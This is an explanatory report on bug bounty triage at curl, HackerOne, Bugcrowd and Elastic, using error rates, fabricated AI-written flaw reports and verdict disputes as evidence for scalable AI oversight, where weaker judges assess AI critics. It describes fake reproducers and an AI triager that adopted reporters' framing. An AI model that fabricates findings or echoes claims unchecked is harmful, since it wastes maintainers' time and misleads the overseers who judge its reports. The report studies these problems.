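# Bug bounty triage as evidence on how reliably flaw reports can be judged

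## How flaw reports are judged, and why this matters for AI oversight

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders to find and report security flaws in an organisation's products. The organisation publishes a list of the systems people may test and the rewards it offers, and anyone who finds a flaw can report it. A vulnerability disclosure programme works in much the same way but doesn't pay for reports. HackerOne, a company that runs both kinds of programme for other organisations, likens a disclosure programme to the slogan "see something, say something".

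Organizations are often legally required to have a disclosure policy. According to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with four partner bodies, American civilian federal agencies must publish such a policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires every supplier operating in the EU to maintain one.

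Whether or not a program pays for reports, strangers send in claims about flaws, many of them wrong, and somebody has to find out which ones are true. Security people call this work triage, and the person or system doing it is the triager. Triagers have spent years judging claims from reporters who gain money or standing when a report is accepted. That makes their record useful to AI safety researchers, who hope to have AI systems criticise one another's work and will also need somebody to judge the criticism.

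### From submission to closing state

Someone might report to Elastic, a search software company with a bounty programme on HackerOne, that its Watcher feature sends a web request to whatever address a user enters. They might title the report "server-side request forgery", the name for a flaw that lets an attacker use a server to contact machines the attacker could not otherwise reach. The report would include a summary, steps to reproduce the behaviour, and an account of the harm an attacker could do, as HackerOne asks.

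The report starts in the state "new". HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* describes what happens next for customers who buy the platform's triage service. An AI system reads the report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes, and assesses whether it is likely valid. It may pass the report to the validation team or leave it to a human intake analyst. When it has enough information and confidence, it can also close the report without a human. If the report isn't closed, it goes to an analyst, who may ask the reporter for more detail. The analyst then writes up the steps to reproduce the flaw and suggests a severity and a reward.

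The vendor, the company that owns the product, then takes over. Vendors differ in how much of the earlier checking they repeat. GitLab, which hosts software projects, tells its engineers in its *HackerOne Process* handbook that they can usually trust the platform's validation, though a colleague checks each severity score. On the disclosure platform that CISA runs for federal agencies, a contractor screens and validates the reports, and the agency concerned then validates each one again (CISA, 2024). At Elastic, a second AI system, the company's own, would review the Watcher report before a security engineer made the final decision.

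If the vendor accepts the report, the report's state becomes "triaged", and everyone treats the flaw as an open problem until it is fixed. Otherwise the triager closes the report. HackerOne's *Report States* lists five closing states, most of which change the reporter's reputation score.

| Closing state | When it applies | Change in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The vendor has dealt with the flaw | +7 |
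| Informative | The information is valid but calls for no action | 0 |
| Duplicate | The vendor already knew of the issue | +2 to −5, depending on the original report |
| Not applicable | There is no valid, reproducible issue and no demonstrated security consequence | −5 |
| Spam | There is no legitimate vulnerability; also covers abuse and advertising | −10 |

These labels do not separate true reports from false ones, since a duplicate can describe a real flaw. "Informative" covers reports outside the programme's scope, risks the vendor has accepted, and reports whose submitters left a request for more information unanswered for 30 days. Other platforms use different categories. Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons*, for example, has a separate label for reports that are out of scope. Any figure for "invalid reports" therefore depends on which labels it counts. *From Reviewers'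 Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of reports published on HackerOne, includes informative and duplicate reports in its table of rejection reasons, alongside spam.

### Three questions inside one verdict

A triager has to decide whether the behaviour occurs, whether it is a security flaw, and how severe it is. The Watcher report shows how much the answers can differ.

Does the behaviour occur? Yes, every time. Anyone can follow the steps and see the request go out.

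Watcher's web requests are usually not a security flaw. *Agents vs. agents*, Elastic's account of its triage, explains that Watcher makes them by design. The behaviour becomes a vulnerability only if a request gets round a security control, such as a list of permitted addresses, or if a user without administrator rights can trigger a request that should be off limits. Triagers can't tell whether it is a vulnerability just by re-running the steps, because they have to know what the product is supposed to do.

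If an ordinary user can trigger the request after all, triagers still have to judge how severe the flaw is. Most programmes use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of judgements, such as what privileges an attacker needs and how much damage follows, into a number. Elastic's triagers ask who the realistic attacker is, whether that person already has equivalent access, and whether the attack needs an unusual configuration. Two people can agree on all the reproduction steps and still disagree about severity.

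The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has long passed flaw reports between finders and vendors, divides the work a little differently. Its *Report Validation* has the analyst check whether a report is in scope and credible, then decide what priority it deserves. But it also separates whether a flaw exists from what its effects are. A reporter can be right about the flaw and wrong about the impact, and a real malfunction with no security consequence is an ordinary bug.

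When neither the vendor nor an independent analyst has confirmed a flaw, CERT/CC weighs the report's own features. Specific detail, an attack scenario and suggested mitigations count in its favour, while vagueness, misused terminology and exaggerated impact count against it. This worked tolerably well when writing a detailed, fluent report took some expertise. A language model can now produce much of the same appearance without that expertise, and Zheng and colleagues expect reviewers to rely more on running the proof of concept.

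The reporter's wording can also sway a triager who does understand the product. Describing a finding as critical shapes how the reader evaluates it, and Elastic considers this influence the largest single source of wrong verdicts by both people and AI. Early versions of Elastic's AI triager adopted the reporter's language without independently verifying it in more than 30% of analyses.

### The same problem in AI oversight

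Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems when people cannot adequately check the work themselves, whether because it is too difficult or because there is too much of it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had in mind systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about code review at OpenAI, Trębacz asks how people's ability to verify code can keep pace with AI's ability to produce it.

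In one proposed form of AI oversight, an AI system produces an answer, a second system points out flaws in it, and a person or a weaker AI judges whether the flaws are real. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained such critics to help people evaluate code. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, conjecture that judging a critique can be easier than writing one, because the critic has already picked out the steps that matter. If they are right, a judge can be weaker than the critic and still be useful.

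In a bug bounty, the product corresponds to the AI's answer, the flaw report to the critique, and triage to the critique of the critique. The experience of judging a critique is also similar to triage. Trębacz recalls several times when she thought the AI reviewer's comment on her own code was wrong and found out only after an hour's digging that it was right. An engineer without an hour to spare would have dismissed a true report.

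There is otherwise fairly little evidence from working practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. The claim seems too strong if OpenAI's code reviewer counts as one, since it comments on proposed changes throughout the company. The claim is more plausible for the elaborate schemes in the research literature, such as formal debates between models.

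Triage is only a partial match for AI oversight, because a triager can often run the software and watch what happens, while nobody can run a business strategy or a historical argument. This makes triage a favourable case for the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested AI critics on code and logic puzzles because a program can check the answers, and they leave open whether their results extend to work that can't be checked this way. Triage is also harsh on the judge in another respect, because some reporters will say whatever gets them paid.

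### Confirmed rate and accuracy

A triager can confirm a flaw that does not exist (a false acceptance) or dismiss a real one (a false rejection). CERT/CC tells analysts to presume a report credible, because a coordinator would rather do extra work on a bad report than turn away a good one. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) says the queues he helped build at Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, followed the same principle. He reasons that wrongly entertaining a report takes an hour, whereas wrongly rejecting one leaves the bug in place and may drive the researcher away. He still thinks the principle is right, but worries that it gives every plausible report an hour of a skilled person's time, which was practical only while plausible but wrong reports were rare.

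Programmes rarely publish either error rate. Instead, they publish the confirmed rate, which is the share of submitted reports that the triager accepted, or its complement, the share closed as invalid. These figures mostly reflect the mix of reports submitted rather than how well triage works.

In an example with invented numbers, a triager receives 1,000 reports a year and accepts 90% of those that describe real flaws and 5% of those that don't. The share of reports describing real flaws falls from 15% in one year to 5% in a later year, roughly as large a fall as the one in the confirmed rate at curl, an open-source tool for transferring data.

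| Among 1,000 reports | 15% real | 5% real |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws submitted | 150 | 50 |
| Real flaws accepted | 135 | 45 |
| Unreal flaws accepted | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| Confirmed rate | 17.8% | 9.3% |
| Share of accepted reports that are real | 76% | 49% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Hours spent on unreal reports per real flaw accepted | 6.3 | 21.1 |

If p is the share of reports that are real, the share of accepted reports that are real (the triager's precision) is

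0.90p ÷ (0.90p + 0.05(1 − p)).

The triager is equally good in both years, but the confirmed rate nearly halves, and the chance that an accepted report is real falls from 76% to about 50%. To bring that chance back to 76%, the triager would have to accept only about 1.5% of unreal reports instead of 5%.

A steady confirmed rate is also weak evidence that reports are judged accurately. Someone who accepted 178 of the first year's reports at random would match that year's confirmed rate, but only 15% of the accepted reports would be real.

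Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is hardly a better guide. In the example, it rises slightly while the accepted pile gets worse. A triager who rejected every report in the second year would be right 95% of the time but would never find a flaw. The opposite problem arose when Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to classify published HackerOne reports. The model was right about 82% of the time, but it accepted some 72% of the invalid reports. Accepting every report would have been more accurate, since 86% of the reports in their collection were valid.

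The last row of the table is based on a cautious guess that each report of an unreal flaw takes one hour to deal with, whatever the verdict. Elastic estimates that a typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes of a senior engineer's time. Splunk, a maker of data-analysis software, estimates two or three hours for manual triage, and five or six for a complex case. Ellis cites a Microsoft figure of at least an hour to establish that a reported issue does not exist.

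Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the written counterpart to the talk, weigh the same quantities for an AI critic. For them a finding is worth showing to a programmer when

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

comes out positive. Leave the false-alarm term aside, and at 15% correct a real finding must save a little under seven times the cost of a check. At 5% it must save twenty times. OpenAI's answer was to train a quieter critic, one that misses some problems and wastes less of the reader's time. A bounty programme cannot retrain the people who write to it.

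### What could measure a triager's accuracy

Measuring how often triagers are wrong requires a source of truth other than their verdicts. Four are available, but each leaves some errors undetected.

The most direct evidence is a reproducer, a script or set of steps that makes the claimed flaw happen. Elastic attempts reproduction on about 40% of the reports that pass its AI analysis, and the attempt confirms the finding roughly half the time. A successful attempt shows that the behaviour occurs, but not whether it is a flaw, as with Watcher. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than it looks, because the triager may not have recreated the right conditions.

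A later exploit can show that a report was wrongly rejected. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and if a flaw from a rejected report appears there, the rejection was a mistake. But many real flaws never attract an attacker, so the lack of a known exploit, even after ten years, doesn't show that the rejection was correct.

An organiser could detect both kinds of error by slipping some reports known to be true and some known to be false into the queue, then counting the wrong verdicts. Researchers testing AI critics do something similar when they have people insert bugs into working code. But a flaw invented for a test may not be as hard to judge as an accidental one.

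The remaining option is a second judge, which is easy to arrange, but agreement between judges is easy to overinterpret. Elastic's AI triager agreed with past human decisions on 85% of 764 reports, but if an engineer had wrongly closed a report, the AI was scored as correct for closing it too. Agreement is stronger evidence when the second judge has not seen the first one's reasoning, and Elastic has a separate AI reviewer assess each report before reading the original analysis.

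Sometimes a report is judged a second time by accident. GitLab's engineers occasionally receive a report and realise that they mistakenly closed an earlier one about the same flaw. They reopen the original and pay the second reporter as well, for bringing the flaw back to their attention. This can only catch a mistake if more than one person reports the flaw.

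## curl: one project's verdicts from 2019 to 2026

curl, the data-transfer tool, has a companion library called libcurl that does the same job inside other programs. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain it. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it, puts the number of installations at about thirty billion, so a bad flaw in curl would be a problem nearly everywhere.

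Few organisations let outsiders see as much of their triage as curl does. The team publishes reports, including the wrong ones, once it has dealt with them, and Stenberg writes about the numbers most weeks. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the routine. The security team had seven experienced maintainers that year, and a new report got its first answer within an hour on average. Several of them would then question the reporter, run any code that came with the report and discuss the claim, which took hours to days. If they accepted it, they published an advisory under a CVE, the public identifier for a confirmed vulnerability.

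Because the same few people gave nearly all the verdicts, the record shows what they decided far better than whether they were right.

### Rewards and the falling confirmed rate

curl opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. The project first paid reporters out of donations, and later the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that raises money from companies, took over the payments. Rewards ran from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk that Stenberg gave at the FOSDEM conference.

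By January 2024 the team had received 415 reports. It confirmed 64 (15%) as vulnerabilities and closed 77 as informative, which usually meant an ordinary bug. The remaining 66% were neither. Stenberg gave these figures in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024) and added that rubbish reports had never been a big problem, because the team could spot them quickly. The confirmation rate was slightly lower in the two years to spring 2022, when the team confirmed 17 of 129 reports, or 13%.

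The confirmation rate fell sharply in 2025. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) put it at about 5% in early July, when two reports were arriving a week. By September, three or four were arriving a week. When the bounty closed in January 2026, Stenberg gave the rate since the start of 2025 as below 5%. By then the programme had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000.

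The drop was too large to be chance. At two to four reports a week, the team received about 100 to 200 in the year. At the old rate, 15 to 30 of them would have been real flaws, but fewer than ten were.

The bounty still attracted good reporters. The team confirmed about 14 vulnerabilities a year through it up to January 2024, and about 11 a year over the next two years. Much of the fall in the confirmation rate came from the growing number of wrong reports. Stenberg also suspects that reporters had already found the easy vulnerabilities in the first five years.

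In the first half of 2025, about 20% of submissions were AI slop, the maintainers' term for AI-written reports that look competent but describe no real flaw. Another 5% were genuine. Some of the remaining three quarters described ordinary bugs. Stenberg called others "human slop", which differed from AI slop only in that the team couldn't immediately tell that an AI had written it, though he often suspected one had. Any count of AI slop therefore includes only the reports that maintainers recognised as AI-written.

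### The WebSocket overflow that wasn't there

On 28 December 2023, a HackerOne user called hackers_ submitted *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*, a report about curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold, and an attacker who controls the excess can sometimes run their own code. The user linked to a line where curl calls `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking that the destination has room for it, and wrote that an overlong value would overwrite adjacent memory.

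The concern was reasonable, since `strcpy` has caused many real overflows. The user linked to an actual line of curl's code, offered a replacement for it, and wrote in good English. The user also had a decent reputation score on HackerOne, and Stenberg thought the report better than the average first submission. Its weak spot was the steps to reproduce. The first was to trigger the WebSocket code "with a crafted request", but the user didn't supply one.

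A call to `strcpy` is dangerous only if text longer than the buffer can reach it, and a triager has to read the surrounding code to find out. Nineteen minutes after acknowledging the report, Stenberg had read that code three times without finding an overflow, and he asked the user exactly where it would happen. The user replied with more made-up claims. Stenberg asked again, and he closed the report as not applicable that afternoon.

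He had probably found everything there was to find within those nineteen minutes. He kept asking because a reader who can't see an overflow may have missed it, and ruling that out is the time-consuming part of refuting a false report.

Reporters can also fake reproducers, which ought to make reports quicker to check. In May 2025 evilginx (2025) sent curl a report, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, with a modified server, an attack script and debugger output. The script sends long runs of the letter A, and the output matches it, showing a processor register that holds 41 repeated eight times, which is how a computer stores eight As. But the debugger session was fabricated. Brockmeier relates that the function where the crash supposedly occurred did not exist in curl. A search for the function's name would have been enough to raise suspicion, yet Stenberg told his audience that he had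 wasted far too much time on the report.

He estimated in July 2025 that every report took three or four team members between half an hour and three hours each. The low end of that range is an hour and a half of work per report. If one report in twenty described a real flaw, the team would spend more than 28 hours on wrong reports for each right one. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

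### Declarations, bans and ridicule

Stenberg tried several less drastic remedies before he gave up the bounty. He first made reporters declare on the submission form whether they had used AI. He had some reason to expect this to help, because in an earlier case a reporter had volunteered that Google's chatbot Bard had found the flaw, and the team dismissed the report quickly. The form worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting that they had used AI.

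Banning reporters failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation when a report is closed as not applicable, but this also failed, because newcomers have no reputation to lose. Stenberg says public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough.

People also kept suggesting an entry fee, which curl would refund if the report proved right. Stenberg rejected this idea in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). He argued that handling international payments and disputed charges would add work, and that the fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws.

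The same post compares flaw reports with pull requests, the changes that outsiders propose to curl's code. AI had made pull requests easier to produce too, but they caused the team less trouble because about 200 automated jobs test each one before a maintainer needs to look at it. Flaw reports have no equivalent automated testing, since their authors can put anything in them and a person has to read each one before anyone knows what to test.

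### Why did the reports improve?

Rewards officially ended on 31 January 2026, and the team moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. Stenberg wrote in the 12 February issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, that reports had become less frequent but that slop had already reached GitHub. The team could not publish invalid reports on GitHub or label them for its statistics, and on 1 March it went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

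The reports changed from then on. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) puts the confirmed rate at 15–16% again, with reports arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Nearly all of them showed signs of AI use, and most were good.

The rewards, the channel and the AI tools had all changed within a few months, so any of them might be responsible for the better reports. The channel is the least likely cause, because the good reports arrived through HackerOne, as the slop of 2025 had. curl's brief absence from HackerOne might have driven away some of the worst reporters, but it is unlikely to have made the others better at finding real bugs.

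There is a better case that the rewards caused the flood. Stenberg thought the money was a big part of the reason, and many bogus reports claimed critical severity, which paid the most. But rewards alone were not enough to cause a flood. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, over the four quarters before curl's bounty closed. curl's report volume rose sharply while theirs stayed flat or fell slightly. Rewards were not necessary either, since a member of the FOSDEM audience said their project had never paid for reports and had still seen a 600% increase.

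After the bounty ended, both the volume of reports and the number of real flaws rose, which is even harder to explain by money. If the loss of rewards had only driven away people who send junk, the confirmed rate would have risen, but the volume would have fallen and the number of real flaws would have stayed about the same. The June release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record according to *Daniel's week* of 26 June 2026, while the bounty had turned up 87 in almost seven years.

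When Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects had noticed the change, people from more than twenty confirmed it, including Firefox, Python, git and the Linux kernel. Changes to curl's own programme could not have caused that. Ruby, which also saw more and better reports, is of particular interest because it was in HackerOne's comparison group and had paid for reports without being flooded. The poll was informal, as Stenberg says, and yielded no confirmed rates. Another complication, reported in *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026, is that the Internet Bug Bounty had paused its payouts that spring, so money had become scarcer outside curl too.

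Better tools explain more of this than the alternatives. They account for the extra real flaws and the spread across projects. They also fit the duplicates curl received, which were detailed, closely matching reports from different people. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, also complained of duplicates in a message that Slashdot reprinted in *Linus Torvalds*. He blamed them on different people finding the same things with the same tools.

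Good AI-assisted reports began arriving before curl ended its rewards. In autumn 2025 Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, and Stenberg soon merged 22 fixes as a result. Willison, in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, later counted 49 completed changes that credited the list. A capable person with good tools could evidently already produce useful reports, and by the following spring many more people could do so.

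Better tools explain less well why the slop disappeared so completely. Some careless reporters presumably began sending better reports because their software had improved, and others may have left because curl had stopped paying bounties. curl's figures can't show how many reporters fell into each group, since there was no otherwise identical project that kept paying.

### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

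A confirmed rate of 15–16% looks like a return to the years before 2024. The rejected reports, however, had changed a great deal.

| Reports to curl | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| 2026, before November | 15–16% | about 43% | about 40% |

The second row is a little rough because its first figure dates from April, while the 43% comes from *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), which was published in November and covers the year up to then. The difference between the rows is still large. More than half of the reports now described something wrong with curl, compared with about a third before, a change that the confirmed rate does not show at all.

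In October, Stenberg wrote in *"ignore the slop"* (2026) that slop had been practically gone since spring. He said AI tools were still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, as were human reporters.

The curl project had struggled with that distinction long before. In March 2022 a researcher reported that a malicious server could trap libcurl in a loop by closing the connection partway through a message in MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol. Because libcurl did not detect the closure, it kept trying to read, using up processor time. Only a time limit or a similar option would stop it, and applications have none by default. The researcher called this a denial-of-service vulnerability.

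Stenberg agreed that the loop was real, but replied that any server can make a transfer last forever if it stops sending data. Applications that need to prevent this will already have set a limit, which also stops the loop, and applications without one were already exposed. He therefore decided, in *This busy-loop is not a security issue* (2022), that it was only "a terribly annoying bug", though the researcher disagreed.

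The argument is good but not conclusive. The loop keeps the processor busy, while a stalled transfer only waits. Stenberg answers that a very fast transfer over a local network can also keep the processor busy, but such a transfer eventually ends. Two competent people could know everything about this flaw and still give different verdicts.

curl has since written many of these decisions down. The curl vulnerability disclosure policy has a section on things that are not security issues, with the reason for each. Small memory leaks are on the list because long-running applications must cope with growing memory use anyway. So are most crashes that a malicious server can cause, since such a server can do comparable harm by stalling. Flaws that need an attacker who already has access to the machine face a higher bar, because that attacker can probably do worse without curl's help. The common question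 is whether the flaw gives an attacker anything new against a user who takes ordinary precautions.

AI tools can apply such a list before anyone sends a report. Nesbitt, in *Not a Security Issue*, ran a couple of AI-assisted scanners over curl's code and found that they had read the policy. One scanner built a 150,000-line configuration file that crashed curl, then filed the crash as an ordinary bug because an attacker would have to get the user to run curl with that file. Nesbitt found fewer worthless results than in comparable runs on projects without a written policy. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a written policy can spare triagers some work with little effort.

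Some cases remain hard to judge even with a written policy. One Friday in April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then decided it was just a bug and withdrew it (*Daniel's week*, 18 April 2026). Skilled outsiders also misjudge which flaws are vulnerabilities. In June, an engineer from Trail of Bits, a security firm working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues. According to *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026, the curl team treated one as a vulnerability. The rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

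By autumn the team was deliberately raising the bar for what counted as a low-severity vulnerability. AI models kept finding strange combinations of libcurl's options that caused unexpected behavior but that no real application was likely to use. Stenberg argues for refusing these reports because a flaw that can hurt nobody does not justify the work a CVE creates. With thirty billion installations, security teams around the world have to check and update their systems after each one.

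curl's maintainers do not know how people use it, as Stenberg says when explaining how he sets severity. "Nobody would do this" is therefore a guess, and overworked maintainers have a motive to make it. They may well be right in nearly every case, but the verdicts alone can't show it.

The higher bar also makes the later figures hard to compare with the earlier ones. In November the team confirmed only 5 of 45 findings from an Anthropic scan, but it would have confirmed more of them under the looser standard it used in April.

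### A refusal that went to appeal

curl is a CVE Numbering Authority, meaning that it issues the CVE identifiers for its own vulnerabilities. A reporter who thinks curl has wrongly refused to issue one can ask MITRE, an American non-profit that helps run the CVE system, to review the refusal. Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* (2026) describes the first such review curl faced, after it had issued 57 CVEs.

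The flaw was in how curl checked the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A wildcard certificate for `*.example.com` covers names such as `www.example.com`. Some builds of curl also accepted it for `.example.com`, with nothing before the dot, although the specification forbids this. An attacker might use the mistake to pass off a fake server as the real one.

To get that far, the attacker would need somebody to enter the address on the victim's machine, because the internet's naming system doesn't allow a name that begins with a dot. The application would then have to connect to that name, and the attacker would have to be running a server there with a matching wildcard certificate. The team fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 and added tests for it, but called the risk "lower than LOW" and declined to issue a CVE.

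The reporter appealed, and MITRE first asked curl for the team's reasoning on 10 February 2026, then again on 28 May and 15 June. Stenberg sent nearly the same answer each time, with a link to the original discussion. MITRE upheld the refusal on 24 June.

This is the closest thing in curl's record to an independent check on a rejected report. It supported the team's decision, but a single case is weak evidence.

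In its letter, MITRE repeats curl's own summary of why the bug was harmless and agrees with it, but adds no analysis. Both sides accepted that the bug existed, so the review tested how the team decides whether a bug is a vulnerability, not its ability to recognise one. A single appeal among hundreds of rejected reports may mean that the rejections were sound, or only that few reporters will spend four months contesting one.

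The possibility of an appeal still limits which reports curl can dismiss. Stenberg wrote in October that the team had discussed dismissing every low-severity report, but that if it refused a CVE for an actual vulnerability, somebody else in the CVE system would issue one.

### The July pause and public verdicts

Accurate reports were as exhausting as false ones. According to *Daniel's week* of 5 June 2026, more than one was by then arriving each day, and each confirmed flaw needed a fix, a history of the affected versions and a published advisory. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* (2026) that his wife had begun to worry about his working hours.

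The curl team stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) is Stenberg's account of the month. One person still emailed him a report, which he ignored. The rules for numbering authorities require an answer within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities, but no such case came up. The maintainers rested and returned to code they had neglected, and Stenberg thought there would be another pause at some point.

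Closing the inbox was plainly a success for the maintainers. Its effect on curl's users is harder to judge, and Stenberg said he did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything. The release of 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including curl's first high-severity one since 2023. People could probably have reported some of them in July if the inbox had been open. A closed inbox adds no false rejections to the record, but it can leave a real flaw unfixed for just as long as a wrongful dismissal would.

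The relief did not last. During one stretch of October, about ten reports a day came in, according to *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, and the team changed its procedure again. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that from 26 October people should report low- and medium-severity flaws on curl's public issue tracker. Only high- and critical-severity reports would stay private on HackerOne. Over the previous few years, the team had quickly judged more than 90% of submissions to be below high severity.

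Stenberg concedes that publishing a flaw before fixing it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit it. He thinks it unlikely that someone will mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and post it publicly, because reporters almost never understate what they have found. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) recommended the policy to other projects as a way to relieve some of the pressure. Stenberg, more modestly, expected each report to need as much work as before but thought more people might share that work.

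The change also lets outsiders see the verdicts while the team is still forming them. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that a maintainer first tags each report as awaiting assessment, and anyone may comment. The team then replaces the tag with one for low severity, medium severity or no vulnerability. Anyone who disagrees can object, and the team will reconsider if convinced. Previously, outsiders could usually read the discussion only after the team had closed the report.

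People other than the reporter can now object to a verdict, so an objector may have nothing to gain from the report's acceptance. But the maintainers who gave the verdict also rule on the objection, and anyone who can't persuade them that a flaw deserves a CVE still has to go to MITRE.

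## HackerOne and Bugcrowd: invalid reports and track-record filters

curl's numbers come from one project and a handful of judges. HackerOne and Bugcrowd take in reports for many organisations at once, so their figures ought to show how common wrong reports are in general. They are less help than they look, because the platforms have rarely counted the same thing twice. HackerOne's attempts to reduce the number of wrong reports are more informative. For over a decade it has kept score of the people who send them.

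### Invalid rates from 2013 to 2026

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, a 2016 economic study by Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, contains two of the earliest figures on invalid reports. Bugcrowd marked 34.5% of submissions to its public programmes as invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. On HackerOne, the share was 54% before the company began working to reduce it.

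HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* (2015) sorts reports into three groups. Reports closed as resolved are "clear signal". Duplicates of resolved reports, and reports of problems the vendor chose not to fix, are "nominal signal". Reports closed as not applicable or spam, and duplicates of those, are invalid. At the outset, 14% of reports were clear signal and 33% were nominal signal, which leaves 53% invalid.

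In March 2016, HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* put the platform's "noise" at 28%, this time counting reports closed as not applicable or spam. HackerOne's current product page, *Hai Triage*, says that 60–80% of submissions are invalid, but it doesn't define "invalid" or give the period covered.

| Period | Platform | Invalid | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
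| January 2013 to June 2015 | Bugcrowd, public programmes | 34.5% | Reports marked invalid; treatment of duplicates not stated |
| Before the 2015 reforms | HackerOne | 53–54% | Not applicable, spam, and duplicates of either |
| July 2015 | HackerOne | 36% | The same |
| March 2016 | HackerOne | 28% | Not applicable and spam |
| Current, no period given | HackerOne | 60–80% | Undefined; probably includes duplicates and informative reports |

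HackerOne's definitions of noise don't support the conclusion that noise halved and then more than doubled. In July 2015, 23% of reports were clear signal, 41% nominal and 36% invalid. If HackerOne had counted everything except resolved reports as invalid, its figure would have been 77%, near the top of today's range. HackerOne promises on its product page to filter out duplicates and informative findings along with spam, so its current noise figure probably includes them too. If so, the mix of reports may be no worse than in 2015.

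The fall to 28% is also hard to interpret. In 2015, 47% of reports to public programmes were invalid, against 15% in invitation-only programmes. If the invitation-only share of reports had grown from about a third to about three fifths, the platform's overall rate would have dropped from 36% to 28% even if neither kind of programme had improved. Nothing shows that this happened, but a platform-wide average can't rule it out.

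Comparisons between platforms are also unreliable, because platforms define validity differently. According to *Leaderboard reputation and streak*, Intigriti counts informative reports, accepted risks and duplicates of valid reports as valid when it scores a reporter. Someone with two accepted reports, five informative ones and three closed as not applicable would score 70% on Intigriti's measure and 20% on HackerOne's measure of clear signal.

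### The surge of 2026

In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, HackerOne co-founder Rice (2026) reports 46,947 submissions in March 2026, a record and 76% more than a year earlier. About 25% of them, or nearly 12,000, were valid and exploitable, a share he says held steady throughout the growth. Of the valid reports, 32% were rated high or critical, up from the usual 26–28%.

If the valid share held steady, valid reports should have grown as fast as submissions, but the annual totals grew much more slowly. HackerOne (2026) counts 92,194 valid reports from July 2025 to June 2026, about 9% more than the 84,900 in the previous edition, the *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*. Much of the later period came before the surge in submissions, which the company dates to February. Even if submissions stayed at the previous year's level through January and then ran 76% higher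 for five months, a constant valid share would have produced about 112,000 valid reports.

Some of June's reports were presumably still waiting for a verdict, and the two sources may not define "valid" in the same way. The gap is still large enough to make the steady 25% doubtful. HackerOne also had a commercial interest in the figure, which it repeated in April in a press release for a new validation product (HackerOne, 2026).

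Lee (2026) writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, and 22% more than in the second quarter. Lee, who runs the company's triage, says the ratio of good reports to bad is improving but gives no rate. The rate could be rising above 25%, or recovering from a fall that HackerOne never published.

By January 2026, curl had been receiving AI-written reports for two years, and autonomous agents had already submitted 560 valid reports on HackerOne itself, according to Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025). Lee's timeline describes that month as part of a "human-only submission era", which can't be literally true. The agents had a validity rate of 49%, about twice the share Rice gives for the whole platform. The definitions may differ, but the comparison is a reason not to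 treat AI authorship as a sign that a report is wrong.

Bugcrowd had a worse March, with its queues growing by 334% in three weeks. It attributes much of the growth to templated reports with little evidence. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes the same episode as a quadrupling of submissions, most of them false or poor. But a queue holds only the reports that triagers have not yet dealt with, so it can quadruple after a much smaller rise in submissions.

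### Reputation, Signal and thresholds

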